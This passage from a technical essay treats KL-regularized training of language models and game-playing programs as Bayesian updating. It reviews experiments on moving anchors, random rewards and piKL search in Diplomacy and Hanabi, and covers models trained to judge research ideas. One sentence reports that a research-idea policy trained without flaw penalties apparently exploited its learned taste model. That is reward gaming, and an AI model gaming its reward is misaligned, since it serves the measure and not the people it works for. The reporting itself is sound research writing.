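Fan tested several training methods on Qwen3 models, giving each the same budget for generating outputs and for training. The first experiment compared the directions in which the methods push the weights of Qwen3-4B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. When samples came from a distribution tied to the starting model, GRPO and an update in the style of PPO, an older method that limits the size of each change, had a similarity of 1.000 in all three runs. Without that tie, their similarity fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. Reward-weighted supervised training had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 with GRPO, even with the tie. These low similarities do not contradict Fan's theory, because two methods can reach the same target by different routes. The experiment does not confirm the theory either, because it compared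 single updates in the last two layers of the network, not final policies.

Training can also fail for lack of evidence, as it did in a second experiment. Fan trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with extended reasoning turned on and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The program could extract an answer from only 0.6% of the outputs, and in 99.2% of the groups of answers to one problem, every answer got the same reward. Equal rewards cancel in the formula for π*, so for those problems the posterior was the same as the prior. Fan then turned off extended reasoning and doubled the limit. The program could now extract an answer from 85% of the outputs, the share of groups with equal rewards fell to 60%, and the total reward rose from 3 to 181.

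The last experiment compared accuracy on 256 validation problems after training on 2,000, with the larger Qwen3-14B as a teacher.

| Method | Problems solved out of 256 |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 83 |
| Supervised warm-up only | 91 |
| GRPO | 97 |
| Supervised training on answers | 100 |
| Reward-weighted context distillation | 106 |

Fan ran each method once, and the 95% interval for the gap between the reward-weighted method and the strongest standard one is −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with the methods being equally good, but they give little evidence of how close any of them came to π*.

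### Sampling from the posterior with Agentic Monte Carlo

Hwang and colleagues applied sequential Monte Carlo to agents that developers can use but not retrain. They recorded runs of the agent on training tasks, then trained a small open model to predict the remaining reward from any point in a run. At test time, these predictions steered 15 copies of the agent. The scores in the table are averages over three trials.

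| Environment and agent | One run | Best of 15 separate runs | Agentic Monte Carlo, 15 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| Online shopping, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Science experiments, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
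| Crafting, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single run came from trying 15 times and keeping the best result. Steering the copies usually helped further, but it hurt GPT-5.1 on crafting. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this agent was already so good that the recorded runs were too similar to train the value model well, so the method sometimes dropped promising copies.

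The paper also compares Agentic Monte Carlo with GRPO on the science tasks, using scores from another paper. With the same small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, as the agent, Agentic Monte Carlo needed 25 copies to beat GRPO. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, it needed only five copies to beat a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained with GRPO, but it also started from a much better prior.

Each score comes from the run with the highest reward, and a draw from the posterior would often be worse, so the scores don't show how well the method samples from π*. Hwang and colleagues also departed from the theory by training the value model on the ordinary sum of future rewards instead of the logarithm of an average exponential. This change would lower the value of the risky project in the earlier example from 0.84 to 0.2. It makes the steering less likely to overvalue lucky outcomes, but picking the best finished run favors them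 again.

### Fixed and moving anchors

Training proceeds in many rounds, and the result depends on the anchor, the policy from which the penalty measures divergence. If the anchor is fixed at the human prior, more rounds on the same rewards bring the policy closer to the same π*, where it then stays.

With a moving anchor, the penalty measures divergence from the previous round's policy. If η is the KL weight in each round and r1, r2 and so on are the rewards, the first round ends at a policy proportional to π0 × exp(r1/η). The second round takes that policy as its prior and multiplies by exp(r2/η). The exponents add, so after k rounds the policy is proportional to

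π0 × exp[(r1 + r2 + … + rk)/η]

If each round uses fresh pilots, this is sequential Bayesian updating, in which each round's posterior is the next round's prior. The right weight for one pilot of each direction is η = σ²/Δ, or 0.5 in the lab's example, and the policy accumulates the evidence from every round. The sum of the rewards over k rounds is k times their average, so independent errors in the rewards tend to cancel as rounds accumulate.

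If each round uses the same pilots, the lab counts them again. The table shows C's probability after five rounds with a KL weight of 0.5, assuming that every pilot of a direction gives the same score as before.

| Data | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor | Correct value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pilot of each direction, reused five times | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| A fresh pilot of each direction every round | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

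A moving anchor overstates the evidence from reused pilots by a factor of five. When the pilots are new each round, a fixed anchor understates their evidence, because each round starts again from the experts and uses only the newest scores. Using the total scores from all rounds as the reward, as coherence requires, corrects the understatement.

The penalty in a moving-anchor run is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved from the human prior. Over the five rounds, the divergences between successive policies are at most 0.11 nats each and add up to 0.40 nats, but the final policy is 1.73 nats from the human prior.

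Some runs anchor to both the human prior, with weight β, and the previous policy, with weight η. If the reward stays the same, the run passes through the same policies as the moving-anchor run but converges to the posterior for β. If the reward changes each round, every update multiplies the contribution of earlier rounds by η/(β + η). With both weights at 0.5, last round's reward counts half as much as this round's.

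Double counting is easy to miss when the reward model is fixed. Each round's new texts and scores look like new evidence, but all the scores come from the same set of human comparisons. With a moving anchor, the policy becomes more confident each round in those comparisons and in any errors the reward model made. The problem is smaller when a program checks the answers, since a correct answer stays correct however often it is counted.

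Moving anchors are common in practice. Zhang's method measures the penalty from the model version that generated the samples. In large training systems, that version is often several updates old because long tasks finish at unpredictable times. A batch can contain samples from several old versions, each with its own target, and Zhang shows that training then settles on a compromise that depends on how old the samples are. Other developers periodically reset the reference policy to the current model. Shah and colleagues note that these resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. Under the Bayesian reading, each reset makes the current posterior the new prior, so any reward reused after the reset is counted again.

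### Training with β set to zero

Many developers who train on checked answers now drop the KL penalty, according to Mittal and colleagues, and several projects report better performance without it. Shah and colleagues got higher scores with smaller values of β when their samples came from the current model. But when Qwen3-4B learned an arithmetic puzzle from samples that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, and a penalty with β = 0.005 in either of its two stable forms steadied it.

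When β is exactly zero, the objective doesn't include the human prior, so any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, even if it sounds nothing like a person. What remains of the prior depends on the training process.

Training still starts from π0. Methods such as PPO and GRPO limit how far each update can move the policy from the version that produced the samples, which works roughly like a KL penalty whose reference policy is replaced each round. In the ideal case, the policy after k rounds on the same reward is proportional to π0 × exp(k r/η), so answers with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under π0.

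The number of rounds then determines the effective β. The policy after k rounds is the optimum for a fixed KL weight of η/k, so with η = 0.5, stopping after two rounds is equivalent to setting β = 0.25, and stopping after five to setting β = 0.1. Developers often stop when validation scores peak, which sets the weight on human judgment without anyone choosing it. Early stopping mattered little in Mittal and colleagues' runs that rewarded correct answers, where Qwen2.5-3B solved 66.8% of Math-500 at its best checkpoint and 66.9% at its last.

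Sampling gives the prior additional influence. Suppose the lab's policy had one adjustable number for each direction and training followed the ordinary gradient of expected reward. The gradient for each number is the direction's probability times its reward above the average. C scores 0.455 above the average and B scores 0.155, but C has a probability of 0.10 and B 0.25, so the gradients are 0.046 and 0.039. A Bayesian update would raise C's log-probability about three times as much as B's, but the gradient moves them almost equally because the policy samples B more often. The low probability the experts gave C therefore slows learning about C even when β is zero.

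### Why reward grows with the square root of the divergence

By itself, the formula for π* explains only part of the square-root relation that Korbak and colleagues noted, because it describes optimal policies at different values of β, while the RLHF experiments followed single training runs. With the moving anchor, a single run passes through the optimal policies for smaller and smaller β, so the formula also applies within a run.

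| Rounds at η = 0.5 | KL from the human prior (nats) | Gain in expected reward | Gain divided by √KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.208 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 0.412 | 0.31 |

The last column is nearly constant, as in the experiments, but it has to fall eventually because the gain can never exceed 0.455. The explanation holds for ideal updates, but a neural network follows this path only approximately because each update also changes its behavior on other prompts.

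### Random rewards

If a coin flip decides the reward, every answer is equally likely to earn it, so the likelihood ratio between any two answers is 1 and a Bayesian would keep the prior unchanged. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses such a reward in experiments where each answer receives 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it is correct.

Some models improve a great deal when trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder competition.

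One explanation is clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. Once a word's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, say 20%, a lucky reward no longer raises it, but an unlucky one still lowers it. A word that already had a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so this asymmetry affects only less likely words. Words that were already likely therefore gain probability on average, even though the rewards contain no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, and amplifying that habit may have helped it, which would be another case of sharpening.

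Tomihari describes another way training can make a model more confident without justification. When a model's internal representations of different texts are similar, rewarding a word in one context also raises its probability in others. In two small models, the average cosine similarity between representations was 0.61 and 0.66. Sampled words are mostly ones the model already favors, so positive rewards tend to make it more confident in general. Subtracting the average reward, as most methods do, should weaken this effect, because about half the updates then lower the probability of the sampled words.

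Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during its original training. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of Math-500, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination alone doesn't explain why random rewards would bring out memorized answers, but it fits well with clipping, because a memorized answer is likely to be one the model already gives high probability.

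Other researchers dispute both the effect and its cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes work that attributed the gains to details of the algorithms and evaluation and found random rewards unreliable and sometimes harmful. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family gain too. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their results are hard to compare.

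Whatever its cause, the 21.4-point gain cannot be a response to evidence. If clipping or contamination explains it, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score only about 7.7 points more than noise did. A lab can run the same check on its own training by shuffling the pilot scores among the four directions many times and training on each version. On average, the policy should stay close to the experts' probabilities. If it consistently moves toward A, the training is amplifying the experts' opinion, and some of any movement on the real scores will come from that amplification.

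## Human priors combined with search in games

In training runs, the code, the reward and the number of rounds all affect the result, so it is hard to tell whether the developer chose the KL weight well. Board games allow a cleaner test because researchers have records of millions of human games, a program can compute the exact position that follows any move, and the human prior can stay fixed while its weight varies. In most of the experiments below, a program starts from a policy that imitates human moves and improves on it without further training, by searching through possible lines of play before each move.

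### Tree search as a KL-regularized problem

AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go, uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move it runs N simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, where a neural network estimates who will win. The estimate then updates the average value, Q, of every move along the line. At each position on the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

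Q(x) + c × π0(x) × √N / (1 + n(x))

Here π0(x) is the probability that a second network assigns to move x, n(x) is how often the search has tried x, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the prior favors and the search has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move with probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

AlphaZero's designers wrote this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) proved in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that it approximately solves a KL-regularized problem with the weight

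β = c√N / (K + N)

where K is the number of available moves. To see why, let s(x) = (1 + n(x))/(K + N), which is roughly the move's share of the simulations. The bonus then equals β × π0(x)/s(x). Each new simulation raises the share of the highest-scoring move and so lowers its bonus, which pulls the scores together. If they all reach a common value α, the shares are

s(x) = β × π0(x) / (α − Q(x))

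This formula also applies to GRPO's reversed penalty, KL(π0, π), so the result is not exactly the Bayesian form. Grill and colleagues also point out that "prior" is AlphaZero's own term for the network's prediction and is unrelated to Bayesian statistics.

Suppose the lab could simulate pilots this way, with c = 1 and the usual mean scores. After 16 simulations β is 4/20 = 0.2, and the target shares are 0.19 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.64 for C and 0.02 for D. If the search has tried A three times, B three times, C nine times and D once, the scores are 0.80, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.50. The next simulation goes to C, whose share of 0.50 is below its target of 0.64. The rule never picks an option whose share is above its target. If the targets stayed fixed, no share could differ from its target by more than (K − 1)/(K + N), which for the lab is 0.15 after 16 simulations and 0.03 after 100.

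| Simulations | β | A, reversed penalty | C, reversed penalty | A, Bayesian form | C, Bayesian form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With the reversed penalty, the probability of a bad option falls only in proportion to β as β shrinks, while under the Bayesian form it falls exponentially. Search with the reversed penalty therefore keeps returning to a bad option that has high prior probability.

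Once N is larger than K, the weight falls as 1/√N, the cautious rate from the PAC-Bayes guarantee. This is slower than the 1/n rate that is right when the lab knows Δ.

Grill and colleagues also used the theory to improve a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. When a policy is computed from the counts of five simulations, every probability is a multiple of one fifth, and a move the search never tries gets probability zero. The new version replaces the counts with the exact solution. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than the original with five simulations per move and about equally well with 24 or more.

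### Predicting human moves in chess and Go

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, ran this search with a prior learned from human games. For chess they used three existing Maia networks, each trained on about 10 million online games between players in a narrow rating band starting at 1100, 1500 or 1900. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games and tested it on about 6,500 later ones. The search used 50 simulations per move.

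They left K out of the formula that converts c into a KL weight, because a Go position can have 362 legal moves and 50 simulations can't cover them. This makes β equal to c/7 here. (Their main text describes the weight as growing with the number of simulations, but in their appendix formula it shrinks, as in Grill's.) Since a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, one nat of KL offsets about 14 percentage points of winning chance when β is 0.29.

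The table shows how often the program's top move matched the human's move, and how often the program with search beat the same network without search. The win rates come from 1,000 games per setting, and the chess win rates are for Maia1900.

| β | Maia1100 accuracy | Maia1500 accuracy | Maia1900 accuracy | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
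| 1.43 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 0.71 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 0.29 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 0.14 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.07 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Every accuracy column peaks at an intermediate weight. The gains are small, at most 1.1 points, but the standard errors are about 0.1 point or less. At a β of 0.14, the Maia1900 and Go programs won more than 90% of their games against the raw networks and still predicted people better than those networks did. Earlier researchers had found that search made predictions of human chess moves much worse, but they had used the settings of a standard chess engine, while Jacob and colleagues used a different range.

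Programs trained on game outcomes without a human prior predict human moves poorly. KataGo, a strong Go program, matched professionals' moves only 35% to 43% of the time, depending on the version.

Search improved the predicted distribution of moves as well as the top choice. To measure this, Jacob and colleagues had to use the formula for s(x) instead of the counts, because fifty simulations sometimes miss the move that the person played. The counts then give that move a probability of zero, which carries an infinite penalty.

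The best weight for prediction was about 0.71 for the two weaker groups of chess players and 0.29 for the strongest group and the Go professionals. Stronger players seem to plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value. More thinking time may have the same effect. For players rated around 1900, search raised prediction accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points (standard error about 0.6) in the slowest games.

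The β that best predicts people's choices describes how they combine habit with calculation, not how far anyone should trust the calculation. Win rates kept rising as β fell. The strongest chess player in the table used a β of 0.07, but it predicted people's choices less well than a model without search. If the lab tuned β to predict its experts' next choices, it would learn how much weight they give to pilots, which could be far too little.

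### Diplomacy and the behavior of other players

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk to each other. AlphaZero-style tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy because the value of an order depends on the other six players' orders, which are revealed simultaneously.

Jacob and colleagues therefore built piKL-hedge, which simulates the current turn for hundreds of rounds. In each round it samples an order for every player, then updates the average reward that each order would have earned against the other players' sampled orders. A player's policy in later rounds approaches the ordinary Bayesian form, with Q as the reward. A network trained on human games supplies the values, and the imitation policy supplies up to 30 candidate orders per player, so the search never considers an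 order outside that list, however good it is.

One piKL-hedge player faced six copies of the imitation policy in 700 games per setting. A player only as strong as the others would average 14.3%.

| β | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0 | 46.5% |

The scores have standard errors of 1.4 to 1.7 points. In 226 held-out human games, the program with β = 0.1 predicted people's orders as well as the imitation policy did, and it scored about 50% higher. The program scored highest at β = 0.001, where it also predicted people's orders better than unpenalized search did. At that weight, a difference of 0.01 in expected score has the same effect as a difference of 10 nats in log-probability under the prior, so the prior only affects the choice between orders of almost equal value.

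In chess, weakening the prior strengthened play throughout the tested range, but in Diplomacy a small penalty beat none, probably because piKL-hedge applies the penalty to all seven players. Without the penalty, it plans as if its six opponents optimize freely, which these opponents didn't. The human prior thus helps predict the other players' orders as well as choose good ones. The advantage was smaller against a mixed pool of eight programs, where piKL-hedge at β = 0.001 scored 32.9% and an unpenalized search program scored 31.3%, with standard errors of 0.7 points.

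DORA, an earlier program, learned Diplomacy by playing against itself with no human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version but does poorly in the seven-player game when the other players aren't copies of itself. More self-play would not necessarily help, because it trains DORA to play with copies of itself. In a game that depends on cooperation, people follow only a few of the many possible conventions, and a program can't discover which ones from games without people.

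### A distribution over KL weights

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single β with a probability distribution over several values. In each simulated round, every player draws a β and uses it to choose an action. Each value can be interpreted as a type of player, ranging from those who follow habit to those who calculate, and no player knows the others' types.

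Using several values of β keeps the program from treating weaker orders as nearly impossible. Suppose the human prior rates two orders equally, but one is worse by 0.02 in expected score. At β = 0.001, the worse order has a probability of about two in a billion. If β is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the worse order's average probability is 14%, because a large β gives the difference in score little weight. The program uses these four values to model every player, then chooses its own orders with β = 0.0001. On the first turn it uses larger values, so that its openings look more like human ones.

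Bakhtin and colleagues also used the method during self-play training, with the anchor fixed at the human imitation policy. They trained two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High used β values of 0.01 and 0.1 in training, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1.

They compared both programs with DORA, which uses no human model, and with BRBot, which treats the human model as perfect. BRBot had learned the best response to players who follow the imitation policy exactly. The table gives scores against a varied population of programs and results from a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each tournament game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program.

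| Agent | Score against programs | Score against people, 50 games each | Rank among 43 regular players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The two intermediate agents, both versions of Diplodocus, clearly outperformed both extremes, DORA and BRBot, in games against programs, but only DORA in games against people. Bakhtin and colleagues say the error margins are too wide to separate Diplodocus from BRBot or to show it is better than the best human players. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. However, three expert players who reviewed games without knowing which agent was which all picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest.

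Bakhtin and colleagues attribute BRBot's weakness to blunders by the imitation policy. That policy sometimes gives orders that a person would rarely give, and an agent trained against it learns to count on them. Searching with the human prior produces a model of human play that makes fewer of these mistakes. A record of expert choices includes mistakes that the experts would correct with a little more thought, so the raw frequencies can be a worse guide to the experts than the frequencies after a mild update.

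### Hanabi and playing with human partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The team scores up to 25 points. People have developed conventions about what a hint implies, so a partner who ignores them is hard to play with.

Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games. They then estimated the value of each move from 10,000 simulated deals of the hidden cards per turn and chose moves by the Bayesian formula. Rewards are in points, so the weights are much larger than in the other games. The score column gives results from 4,000 games in which two copies of the program played together.

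| β | Human moves predicted | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| 10 | about the same | 15.2 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 |

At β = 10 the program matched people's moves as often as the imitation policy did and scored over six points more. The exponential factor leaves a move that loses one point in expectation with 90% of its weight relative to a better move, but leaves a blunder that loses 20 points with 14%. The team forfeits every point if it loses all three lives, and most of the imitation policy's low score comes from occasionally sampling bad moves. The imitation policy averaged 19.7 when it always took its most probable move.

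Inaccurate value estimates cause part of the drop at β = 0. The program guesses its own cards with a network trained on the imitation policy's games, and it assumes that its partner will play like that policy. The guesses and the assumption both become less accurate as the players move away from the policy. In a version where one player searches and both always take their top move, unpenalized search averaged 22.8 with the network's guesses and 23.5 with exact calculation. Search with the guesses and a penalty of β = 0.5 averaged 23.1. So in that version the penalty helped mainly by keeping play close to the imitation policy, where the estimates were reliable, and better estimates made it unnecessary.

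Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the approach with human partners in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the penalized search with a range of β values and train a new imitation policy on the resulting games. A large β produces something like an average player and a small one a strong player who still follows human conventions. Copies of this policy scored 21.8 to 22.7 together, depending on β, compared with 19.7 for plain imitation.
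2. Train an agent by reinforcement learning to play well with that policy, adding β ln π0 to the value of each move when choosing. This β can be small, because it mainly settles choices between moves of nearly equal value.
3. During real games, search again with a large β that keeps the agent close to its trained policy, so that the search overrules it only to avoid a severe mistake.

In the first experiment, the agent played with people of varied skill whom it had never met, and it did better than human experts in the same role. In the second, expert players played repeatedly with this agent and with one trained as a best response to plain imitation, and this agent did better. These results support the human prior more directly than prediction accuracy does, because the experiments measured how well teams with real people performed.

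### Simulated outcomes and real ones

A chess program's simulations are reliable because the rules are exact. If a line of play ends in checkmate, that result stands however the prior rated the first move. The program can run as many simulations as its computing budget allows. In chess, Go and Diplomacy, networks trained largely on the results of human games estimate who is winning, so human games supply both the prior (the moves people chose) and much of the evidence (who won afterward).

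The lab has no rules from which to compute a research project's outcome. It could train a model on past projects and simulate thousands of pilots of C, but every simulation would share that model's errors. At the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier for pilots, the simulations could never count as more than 3.3 independent ones. With σ and Δ at 0.5, β should then never fall below 0.15. AlphaZero's rule with c = 1 would lower β to 0.01 after 10,000 simulations, making the lab almost certain of C from evidence equivalent to at most 3.3 independent pilots.

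## Applying the update to judgments about research

Several teams have recently trained or tested language models on choices like the lab's. Most start from a general-purpose language model in place of the human prior. The training signal is human opinion (a researcher's rating of an idea), delayed opinion (the citations a paper later collects) or a result (the score a method reached when someone ran it). How much weight the signal should get depends on its kind, because citations partly repeat what experts already thought, whereas an experiment can contradict their views.

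### Citations as delayed opinion

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers has more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. The papers in a pair came from the same subfield and period, and one led the other by at least eight citations and at least 30%. The model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts and picks a paper. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper, and the KL weight is 0.03.

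In the tests, an answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-30B before | Qwen3-30B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations, 1,000 pairs like the training pairs | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, 904 pairs from 2025 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
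| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference, 611 pairs | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Citations of biology preprints, 160 pairs | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The authors' fame does not explain all of this, because both models still gained at least eight points on the 541 pairs where both papers were linked to the same computer scientist. However, Scientific Judge reads the abstracts of finished papers, which often report results, while the lab has to choose before any results exist.

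At β = 0.03, the update raises the log-odds of a right answer over a wrong one by 33 nats. That is reasonable for judging which paper has more citations, because the citation record settles the question. It is far too much for judging which research was more worth doing, because a citation count is only weak evidence of that. The right β for the same reward therefore depends on what the lab wants to learn from it.

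The third row of the table shows that citations are not independent of expert opinion. Scientific Judge was trained only on citations, yet it became 12 to 14 points better at predicting reviewers' scores. The review pairs were easy because they paired the best-rated papers with the worst-rated, but citations and reviews must still favor many of the same features.

Suppose experts pick the better of two directions 70% of the time, so their verdict adds 0.85 nats to the log-odds that the direction they favor is better. Citations also favor the better direction 70% of the time, but in 80% of cases the people citing simply follow the experts, and in the other 20% they judge for themselves. If the citations agree with the experts, they add only 0.09 nats. Starting from even odds, the favored direction then has a 72% chance of being better. A lab that treated the citations as independent would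 add another 0.85 nats instead and put the chance at 84%.

Citations that disagree with the experts count for the full 0.85 nats, because only people who judged for themselves can disagree. A lab should therefore heavily discount citations that confirm its experts' judgments and give full weight to those that contradict them, which happens for about one pair in twelve here. Raising β can't do this, because it discounts both kinds equally.

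### Training a model to propose research

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge to train Scientific Thinker, which reads a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. For each paper it writes eight proposals, and the judge compares every pair. A proposal's reward is the share of the other seven it beats. After training on 4,000 papers, the larger version beat its starting model on 81.5% of 200 test papers, as judged by majority vote of three AI models.

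When an untrained Qwen3-4B served as the judge, the win rate was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving the policy toward what an ordinary language model already prefers, which resembles the sharpening described earlier. The citation data added 8.5 points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the final measure is also AI opinion.

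The KL weight β for Scientific Thinker was 0.001. One win over another proposal raises the reward by 1/7, which counts as 143 nats of evidence at that weight. If each verdict is right 77% of the time, as the judge was on published papers, a win provides about 1.2 nats, which corresponds to a β of about 0.12. The target policy therefore overweights the judge's evidence more than a hundredfold. Training made only one pass over the 4,000 papers, so the trained policy probably stopped well short of that target.

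GRPO, the method used here, also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A group of nearly equal proposals therefore pushes the policy as hard as a group with large differences, which discards information about the strength of the evidence. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common KL weight for training on checked answers and tests a much larger one, β = 1, on small models. The penalty and the division each changed the results, but applying both gave about the same outcome as applying neither. The formula for π* roughly predicts this, since enlarging the reward has the same effect as reducing β.

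### Individual researchers' opinions

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three AI models each rate 2,000 AI-written ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. For each rater, they trained a separate reward model on the ratings for 320 of the requests and tested how often it ordered pairs of ideas from the other 80 requests as the rater did.

| Whose preferences | Trained on that person's ratings | Trained on the other PhD's ratings | Trained on an AI model's ratings |
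| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Another PhD researcher's ratings were almost as good a guide as the person's own, but the AI models' ratings were much worse. A lab that replaced its experts' judgments with an AI model's would therefore get a different prior. Some of the gap may be due to format, because the reward models trained on AI ratings also read a literature review. Because the two PhD researchers judged ideas similarly, their votes are probably not independent evidence about which ideas are good.

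Gu and colleagues used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy that proposes ideas. PhD 1 preferred their policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and PhD 2 did in 17 of 30. A fair coin gives 19 or more heads in 30 tosses about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the policies learned what the researchers like.

The reward also included penalties from a separate AI judge for flaws such as invented claims and infeasible plans. One of the AI raters preferred the full method to a version without these penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to a version without the learned taste in only 51. Without the penalties, the policy apparently exploited the taste model. Even a perfect taste model would predict only what a researcher likes, and Gu and colleagues note that researchers would have to carry out the ideas to find out whether they have any impact.

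### Opinion with hindsight

A judge who knows what happened after a proposal was written should judge it better. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* to build a prior for research proposals, mostly in quantum computing. An AI teacher uses later evidence, such as follow-up papers and citations, to find where a student model misjudged a proposal. The teacher then revises the student's written scoring rules without revealing the outcomes. The student's weights never change, and at test time it receives only what was known when the proposal was written.

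The signal is still opinion, because a panel of AI models decided which proposal in each pair was better after seeing the later evidence. With one small model as the student, rules refined with hindsight matched the panel on 66.7% of test pairs, compared with 53.3% for rules refined without hindsight and 56.7% for the original rules. All the published scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the test had only 30 pairs. If so, the rules refined with hindsight matched the panel on four more pairs than those refined without it.

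The method then adapts this general prior to an individual researcher. Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each made 15 comparisons for training and 10 for testing. On a score that gives more weight to confident choices, the general prior alone got 0.680 and the adapted version got 0.693. When Fan and colleagues adapted other priors with the same 15 comparisons, the scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.667. The choice of prior thus mattered much more than the 15 comparisons, as expected with so little data.

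### Is a language model a human prior for research?

In all this training, any KL penalty would hold the policy near a general-purpose language model. Whether that also keeps the policy near human judgment depends on how closely the model's proposals resemble what people choose to work on. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people in those areas published in 2026.

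The human baseline was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The models reached about 26% of this baseline for the literature they cited and 18% for the ideas they proposed. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals helped little.

The models came closest to people in their choice of problem and motivation. In machine-learning systems, 28% of the human papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, and 4% shared an approach. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked from assigned topics, 1.8% of the human papers shared a problem with its proposals, and 0.1% shared an approach.

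A published paper records what people chose to do, which is the kind of data imitation training uses. The low overlap therefore suggests that an untrained language model assigns very little probability to many approaches that experts would take. A KL penalty toward this model would preserve its tendencies rather than the experts', and a training run that samples from it would rarely try those approaches.

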